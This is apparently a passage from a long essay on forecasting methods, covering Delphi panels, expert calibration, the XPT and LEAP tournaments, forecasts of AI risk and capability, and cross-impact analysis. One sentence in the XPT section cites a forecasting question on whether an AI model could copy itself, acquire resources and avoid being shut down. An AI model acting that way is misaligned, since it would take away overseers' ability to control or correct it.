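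In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted; they were less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, warns that there were few validation studies and that many left out the conditions, so it was hard to tell which features of the method improve accuracy.

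Part of a panel's advantage over a single expert is arithmetic. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, because if it is too high, the answers above it are at least as wrong, and if it is too low, the answers below it are. A panel therefore does at least as well as a typical member even if the rounds don't improve anyone's answer. It may still do worse than its best member, who may be hard to identify.

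### Asking for ranges and testing the experts

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) modifies Delphi to produce probabilities. An Australian team developed it during the IARPA forecasting tournament. Experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see the anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence without pushing for agreement. Each expert then answers privately again, and the organisers combine the second answers with a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the protocol to risks from AI.

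For an uncertain quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the true value lies in that range. She might say 6 to 16, with a best guess of 10 and 60% confidence. To compare her range with others, the organisers stretch it to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 4 to 19. This assumes her 60% is accurate, so an overconfident expert's range will still be too narrow after stretching.

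Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, tests experts' confidence. Experts answer about ten seed questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her highest value.

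Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss that pattern by at least as much as she did. Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to decide how much weight to give her answers to the real questions. The table uses invented results for two experts.

| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
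|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | 0.68 | 0.005 |

The overconfident expert's ranges are much more informative, but the careful expert gets 99% of the combined weight. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score, commonly 0.05, and give no weight to anyone below it.

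Ten questions give only a rough test of calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of missing at most one of the ten, and a well-calibrated expert would miss one on average. Good seed questions are also hard to find for distant events. An organiser could ask about last year's losses from cybercrime, but a good answer shows little about whether the expert can judge the effect of AI in 2040. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study mainly about panels simulated by language models, describes performance weighting and structured aggregation as standard in high-stakes fields. In fields such as nuclear safety, experts can at least answer seed questions about similar equipment.

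### Delphi studies of AI risk

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, used a modified Delphi to estimate how much AI could help criminals attack computer systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. With invented figures, 100 attackers each making ten attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year.

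Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these quantities for one of the nine models, while language models playing the role of experts estimated them for all nine. The human experts judged how each quantity would change if an AI system could solve a given task from the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark. They answered twice, with a facilitated discussion of their main disagreements in between.

The experts agreed much more closely on success rates than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the amount of damage. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, unlike the other quantities, which have no upper limit. Since the model multiplies three of those other quantities, experts who differ by a factor of three on each could differ 27-fold on the total. Estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts agreed least about the more capable systems, which matter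 most for forecasting. They also differed widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that other experts can identify which quantities they dispute. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as an obstacle to models of this kind, and a panel of nine with no seed questions doesn't remove that difficulty.

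*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

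The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments did nothing beyond their existing practices. The highest figure was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The interval reflects uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts may have differed far more. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

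The numbers depend heavily on the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian government might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk. The risks overlap too. Someone who uses AI to build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the 24 percentages cannot be added together. The panel also did not estimate how one risk would change the chance of another, which cross-impact analysis tries to do.

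Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. A comparison with LEAP shows why that warning matters. The median answers of LEAP's experts imply about a 15% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single risk causing at least a million deaths or the same financial loss. The panel's wider definition of intangible harm, the assumption of no new precautions, and the use of an average instead of a median may account for some of the difference. But the two groups may also disagree, and the outcome that could settle which is closer won't be available until 2031.

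## Forecasting tournaments and panels on AI

Nobody can score the Delphi panel's estimates of AI risk until the five years they cover have passed. A forecasting tournament gives faster feedback. Its organisers ask many questions that close soon, score every answer, and then focus mostly on the people who did best.

### How a tournament finds good forecasters

The questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June, typically close within weeks or months. Forecasters can change their probabilities on any day until then. In the best-known tournaments, organisers calculate a Brier score for each day and average them, which rewards forecasters for reacting to news early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. A forecaster who says 20% for 60 days and 90% for the last 40 scores 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.388. One who makes the same change with ten days left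 gets a worse score of 0.577.

Forecasters usually choose which questions to answer, so they could look skilled by picking easy ones. Organisers can correct for this by comparing each person's score with the typical score on the same question. They also have to allow for luck. If 3,000 equally skilled people took part, 60 would still finish in the top 2%, but on average they would do no better than anyone else the following year.

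Philip Tetlock became interested in scoring experts in the 1980s, when he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of the teams in the IARPA tournament. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them and put some into teams that shared information. Both measures improved accuracy. After two years, the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding its rivals.

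The project called the top 2% of each year's forecasters superforecasters and had them work together. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that these forecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not explain. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now also gives the title to people who do very well in its public tournaments.

Superforecasters still do well on short-range politics. The day before the American elections of November 2026, they gave probabilities for 16 Senate races. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), their average Brier score was 0.086, better than the 0.101 of the betting site Polymarket. Those figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided at the time, but the superforecasters would be ahead either way. The result is weaker evidence than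 16 separate wins would be, because a single correct view of the national mood could explain much of the gap. The superforecasters rated the Democrats' chances higher than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Questions about human extinction don't suit the usual tournament format. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and that good near-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to adapt the format to such questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or extinction risk in general.

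The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the reasoning of another. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They earned money for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy on long-range questions, it also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

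The table shows the median probabilities of events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's people die within five years.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, six times for extinction from any cause and eight times for extinction caused by AI. People often quote these numbers carelessly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as near 3%, which is only the experts' figure. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave 6% and 1% as the AI figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential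 risks*, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

Few people changed their minds during the four-month tournament, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Several participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One said that he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by then, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls because he doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics.

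The two groups were also selected in different ways. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% estimate comes from people unusually committed to the subject. The superforecasters had earned their title on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, where the status quo usually holds.

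### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
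| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Better language models drove all four outcomes, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying each group's probabilities would make all four together about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes had to happen together or not at all, they would count as only one piece of evidence, and the ratio would be between two and four.

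The experts' advantage disappears once the other subjects are included. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Experts in both fields expected more from their technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore have come from enthusiasm as well as insight.

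Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

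The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects individual scores, which would hide a modest relationship. The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

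### What lay behind the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held eight weeks of further debate between 11 people who thought AI very dangerous and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Participants read, discussed the question online and met by video call. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

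The question was whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their numbers did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain the gap either. Participants looked for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would bring the two sides closer, but one of the best was expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. That question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources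 and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

The groups also agreed on some questions despite their different headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave a similar 30%.

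The two groups differed mainly on timing. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100, nearly twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. The comparison is loose, because the thousand-year question also included large falls in population or wellbeing. But the sceptics clearly expected the danger to come late. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

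The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the spread of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried group relied on many-step arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more steps than predicting more of the same. Another replied that this was probably true but still sided with the sceptics, arguing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the worried group's argument is wrong too. The Olympiad forecasts weaken that reply, because they show that forecasters with excellent records can be badly wrong about AI.

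### A standing panel

The XPT collected forecasts over a single summer. LEAP, the panel whose scenario question caused the confusion described earlier, asks its members new questions in regular waves and plans to repeat old ones to track how their views change. It began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, of whom fewer than one in ten joined. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups did not change the main results. This weighting can correct for differences in profession or seniority, but not for any tendency of people who find AI exciting to join more often.

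Panelists typically forecast an uncertain quantity by giving three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. LEAP pays its panelists partly according to strictly proper scores. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The three numbers let the researchers separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Suppose two panelists expect AI to use 5% and 15% of American electricity in 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25. Each guess is 5 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 25, and each source accounts for half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found nearly the same split across the panel's questions, with 49% of the variation within forecasters and 51% between them. Someone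 who consults a single expert therefore misses about half of the uncertainty.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the first survey's question about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks credit cards at 7, as a technology of the decade, and electricity at 8, as a technology of the century. The institute reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050.

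The next survey asked about catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The median expert's probabilities depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For the smaller accident mentioned earlier, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 70%, against the experts' 62%. The XPT and LEAP used different questions and people, so nobody can measure how far the two groups have converged. But superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did over nine months of AI progress, while months of paid argument had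 changed hardly anyone's forecasts.

LEAP's forecasts of AI's abilities have quickly become outdated. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the miss was less dramatic than it looked because the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

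### The Millennium Prize forecast

Two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were solved in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's developers certified it the next day.

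LEAP had asked about this a year earlier. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025)). For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

The 60% figure is a poor test because it covers the next 14 years. The forecasts for earlier dates are more useful, but what they imply for 2026 depends on how panelists read the question. A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, at least two years after publication. Panelists who ignored that rule were forecasting the proof itself, so anyone who gave it 10% by the end of 2027 must have given it less than 10% by the autumn of 2026. For panelists who applied the rule, a proof in 2026 could count from late 2028, and a straight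 line between 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030 gives about 13% by the end of 2028. On either reading, the median expert gave proofs this early roughly a one in ten chance.

Events with a one in ten chance sometimes happen, and the two proofs in eleven weeks were not independent surprises, because they came from the same leap in ability. Still, this is another forecast that missed in the same direction as those for the Olympiad and the coding test.

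The official scores may not reflect any of this. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he lowered his 2027 forecast almost to zero after finding the two-year rule. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no, and he will then score better on it than most of the panel.

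The answer to the 2030 question depends on how quickly the Clay institute acts. It took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes that long again, a panelist who foresaw both proofs and said 95% for 2030 will get a Brier score of 0.90, while one who was certain that AI could never solve such a problem will get a perfect score of 0. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed, though Scientific American describes the Clay problem as solved "as written". If judges conclude that people did the work with AI's help, LEAP's panel of five specialists will have to decide how much the AI contributed.

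Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the median. The biggest influence on it was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities dismissed the remark or didn't mention it, and one quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Another company solved one first, close to the date Hassabis had suggested.

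### Who underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI timelines, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

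| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
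| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers did even worse on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

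Todd chose which forecasts to include and graded his own, so the ranking of groups is only rough. Forecasters look more accurate in other comparisons. Epoch AI found that the median respondent to its survey had expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Epoch AI's respondents probably follow AI more closely than the average expert on a broad panel.

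Some forecasters also overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the *AI 2027* scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by a wider margin. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. They mainly underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue.

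### Why base rates fail on a fast trend

Superforecasters typically start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for the details of the case. This works well for coups and elections because the conditions that produce them change slowly. It fails when the cause of an event is growing steadily but has not yet reached the level at which the event occurs.

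Suppose a machine's ability starts at 1, doubles every year and must reach 1,000 to pass a test. After nine years, its ability is 512 and it has never passed. A common rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives an event that has not happened in n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one, which is 9% here. But the machine will pass the next year, when its ability reaches 1,024. The base-rate estimate falls with each year of failure, even though the machine is getting closer to passing.

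The base rate can also depend on how a forecaster counts, as with the Millennium problems. One was solved in the 25 years after the prize was announced, which implies an 18% chance of another solution in the next five years. Mayland pointed out that the seven problems had been open for about a century on average. One solution in 700 problem-years, applied to the six remaining problems, gives only 4%. Neither estimate accounts for AI. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities reasoned this way, and few of those who gave high ones mentioned base rates.

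People also misjudge trends they know about. Todd admits to not appreciating that, on a steady exponential curve, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the score to rise only from 10% to 12% in that time. The curve has to flatten as the score approaches 100%, so exponential reasoning works best in the early stages, when forecasters are most likely to dismiss the technology.

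People who think in doublings still have to choose a doubling time. When LEAP asked about METR's measure of task length in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies one doubling every seven months. Todd forecast 6 hours, which implies one every four. Seven months was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, but progress had been faster since 2024. It is usually sensible to assume that a recent burst will fade, and Todd did so in earlier forecasts, placing many of them halfway between the old trend and the new one. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

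Extending a trend is also a way of using the past, and nobody in the XPT beat it. But it requires a quantity that someone has measured for years and a reason to think that whatever drives it will continue. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them largely by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that this helps much less with politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly decide how AI will turn out. Most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political ones did not.

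A forecaster estimating the probability of a treaty on AI training needs both trends and base rates. She can extend a trend to estimate when AI will be able to do something alarming, but to estimate whether governments will then reach an agreement, she is better off starting from how often they have done so before.

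## Making linked events agree: cross-impact analysis

Suppose a panel gives a deadly AI accident a 25% chance and a treaty on AI training a 20% chance. The probability that both happen could be anything from 0% to 20%, because the panel judged each event separately. In 1966, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had run RAND's 1964 Delphi forecasts, set out to address this problem. In their method, cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how much each event would change the chance of every other event, and a calculation then shows what all the estimates imply together.

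The first version of cross-impact analysis was a game. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that Kaiser Aluminum gave away thousands of copies to mark its hundredth anniversary. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects on other events, such as making event 12 more likely and event 53 less likely. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes it was better to invest in a different event that would make the first more likely.

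### The program of 1968

Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at the University of California in Los Angeles. It worked like this:

1. List the events and give each a probability of happening by a certain date.
2. For every pair, judge whether the first event would help or hinder the second, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Pick an event at random and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its probability.
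4. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of all the events not yet settled.
5. Carry on until every event is settled, which gives one possible future.
6. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times and count how often each event happened. These frequencies are the new probabilities.

Schindler (1979) sets out the adjustment formula in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School. Rearranged so that a positive *a* raises the probability, it is

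P′ = P + aP(1 − P), where a = ±S × (t − m)/t

P is the old probability and P′ the new one. S is the strength of the effect, t is the number of years until the forecast date, and m is the number of years until the first event happens. Suppose a licensing law for AI has a 30% chance of passing within ten years, and an accident in year three makes it more likely, with a strength of 0.8. Seven of the ten years remain after the accident, so a is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The law's probability rises to 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 42%.

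Gordon and Hayward chose this formula because it was convenient and intuitively appealing, and they invited others to try different ones. It always gives a valid probability, but it barely changes the probabilities of unlikely events. Selwyn Enzer later pointed out that even the strongest possible boost from another event raises a 20% probability only to 36%. A 1% probability can't rise above 2%, so the formula is a poor choice for catastrophes, which may be very unlikely until something else goes wrong.

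Estimating the probability of a rare outcome also takes many more than 1,000 runs. A future with a 0.1% probability turns up on average once in 1,000 runs, and often not at all.

### What two probabilities allow

Let A be the event that AI does most of the research at a leading AI company by 2030, and B the event that a major government requires a licence to train the largest models by then. A forecaster gives A 50% and B 30%. (The figures are invented.) In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 30. At most, all 30 of the futures with B are among the 50 with A, so P(B|A) cannot exceed 30/50, or 60%. In general,

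max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) / P(A)

The lower limit matters when both events are fairly likely. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and another 60%. Both events must happen in at least 10 and at most 50 of every 100 futures, so if the second happens, the first has a probability between 17% and 83%.

Suppose the forecaster says that B has a 45% chance if A happens. The two then happen together with a probability of 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5%, compared with 15% if they were independent. Her three numbers determine the rest of the table:

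| | Licence required | No licence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | 22.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| It does not | 7.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

If A doesn't happen, B has a 15% chance (7.5/50). If B happens, A must have a 75% chance (22.5/30). A forecaster who gives A a 60% chance if B happens has contradicted herself, because that would make the chance of both 18% instead of 22.5%.

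The 1968 program broke these rules because it made no adjustment when an event failed to happen. When it settled A first, it would have raised B to 45% if A happened and left B at 30% if not. B would then have averaged 37.5%, even though the forecaster's 30% already accounted for the chance of A.

The program would have been right if she had judged B on the assumption that A would not happen. She would then have started from 15%, and the average of 15% and 45% is 30%. Gordon describes both ways of asking for starting probabilities and prefers the one in which experts already allow for the other events. The program should then return roughly the experts' starting numbers, and a large difference means some of their answers conflict.

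### Odds, and the order of events

Later versions adjust odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are P/(1 − P), so B's odds are 0.43 at 30% and 0.82 at 45%. When A happens, the program multiplies B's odds by 0.82/0.43, or 1.91. When A does not happen, it multiplies them by 0.41, which lowers B's probability to 15%. Any positive odds convert back to a valid probability, and a large enough multiplier can make an unlikely event likely. For example, multiplying the odds of a 20% event by 20 raises its probability to 83%.

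With two events and coherent answers, this gives exact results in either order. With three, it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose C is the event that AI does most of the research at a second company and, as an extreme case, A and C always happen together. Learning that C happened then adds nothing to learning that A happened, so B should rise only to 45%. But the program multiplies B's odds by 1.91 twice and reaches 61%. If neither A nor C happens, it multiplies B's odds by 0.41 twice and gives B 7% instead of 15%. B's overall probability is 34% if the program settles B last and 30% if it settles B first.

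Random order causes a larger problem when someone uses the program to ask "what if?". In Gordon's chemical industry example, he sets the probability of one event, greater government intervention, to 100% and runs the program again. The last column of the table below is the midpoint between each event's starting probability and its probability in the matrix if intervention happens.

| Event | Starting probability | Matrix's probability after intervention | Program's result | Midpoint |
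|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% | 12.5% |
| Chemists do much of their research on computers | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| The industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% | 30% |

The program roughly halved every effect, probably because it picks events in random order and so settled the other event before the intervention in about half of the runs. Gordon took the rise from 20% to 29% as the main consequence of intervention, but the matrix entry for that event's probability given intervention was already 40%. Settling the known event first would avoid this.

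### Cause or evidence

The same matrix contains a deeper contradiction. In it, a boom in plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20% to 30%, and intervention lowers the chance of a boom from 15% to 10%. These answers make sense as claims about causes, because a boom could provoke regulation, which could then hold the industry back. But they cannot both be true as conditional probabilities. If learning of a boom makes intervention more likely, learning of intervention must make a boom more likely. The chance of both events happening is 4.5% by the first answer and 2% by the second. Gordon checked the 30% against the limits and it passed, because the limits apply to each answer separately.

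Schindler reports that Mitchell and Tydeman found people were often unsure what the questions meant. Many took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". Enzer and Alter blamed early versions of the method for describing events with no real order in time. Dating the events helps by making the direction of cause clear. If the events are "plastics use grows sixfold by 1995" and "intervention increases between 1995 and 2000", only the first can affect the second, and the effect of intervention on plastics use after 2000 becomes a separate question.

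Checking probabilities in pairs can miss contradictions, even when everyone understands the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of being the first to build a certain AI system. Only one can be first, so she says that if one of them is, the others have no chance. Each pair passes the check because its probabilities add up to 100%, but the probabilities for all three add up to 150%, which is impossible.

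In the early 1970s, Norman Dalkey of RAND worked out the conditions a whole matrix must meet to be consistent, and how to calculate the probabilities of complete futures from a consistent matrix. Few matrices met these conditions. Jackson and Lawton (1976) concluded in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* that these difficulties "preclude its use as a quantitative technique in its present form". They still recommended the method for starting discussions, and thought that some results could serve as a rough guide.

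Others tried to keep the method by changing what its numbers meant. Murray Turoff assumed that people's answers were consistent, and let them revise their numbers on a computer until the results looked right to them. *Problems in futures research* (Helmer, 1977) proposed an explicitly causal version. Analysts can use a causal model to study what a policy would change, but the model needs dates and a separate treatment of feedback.

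### Fewer questions

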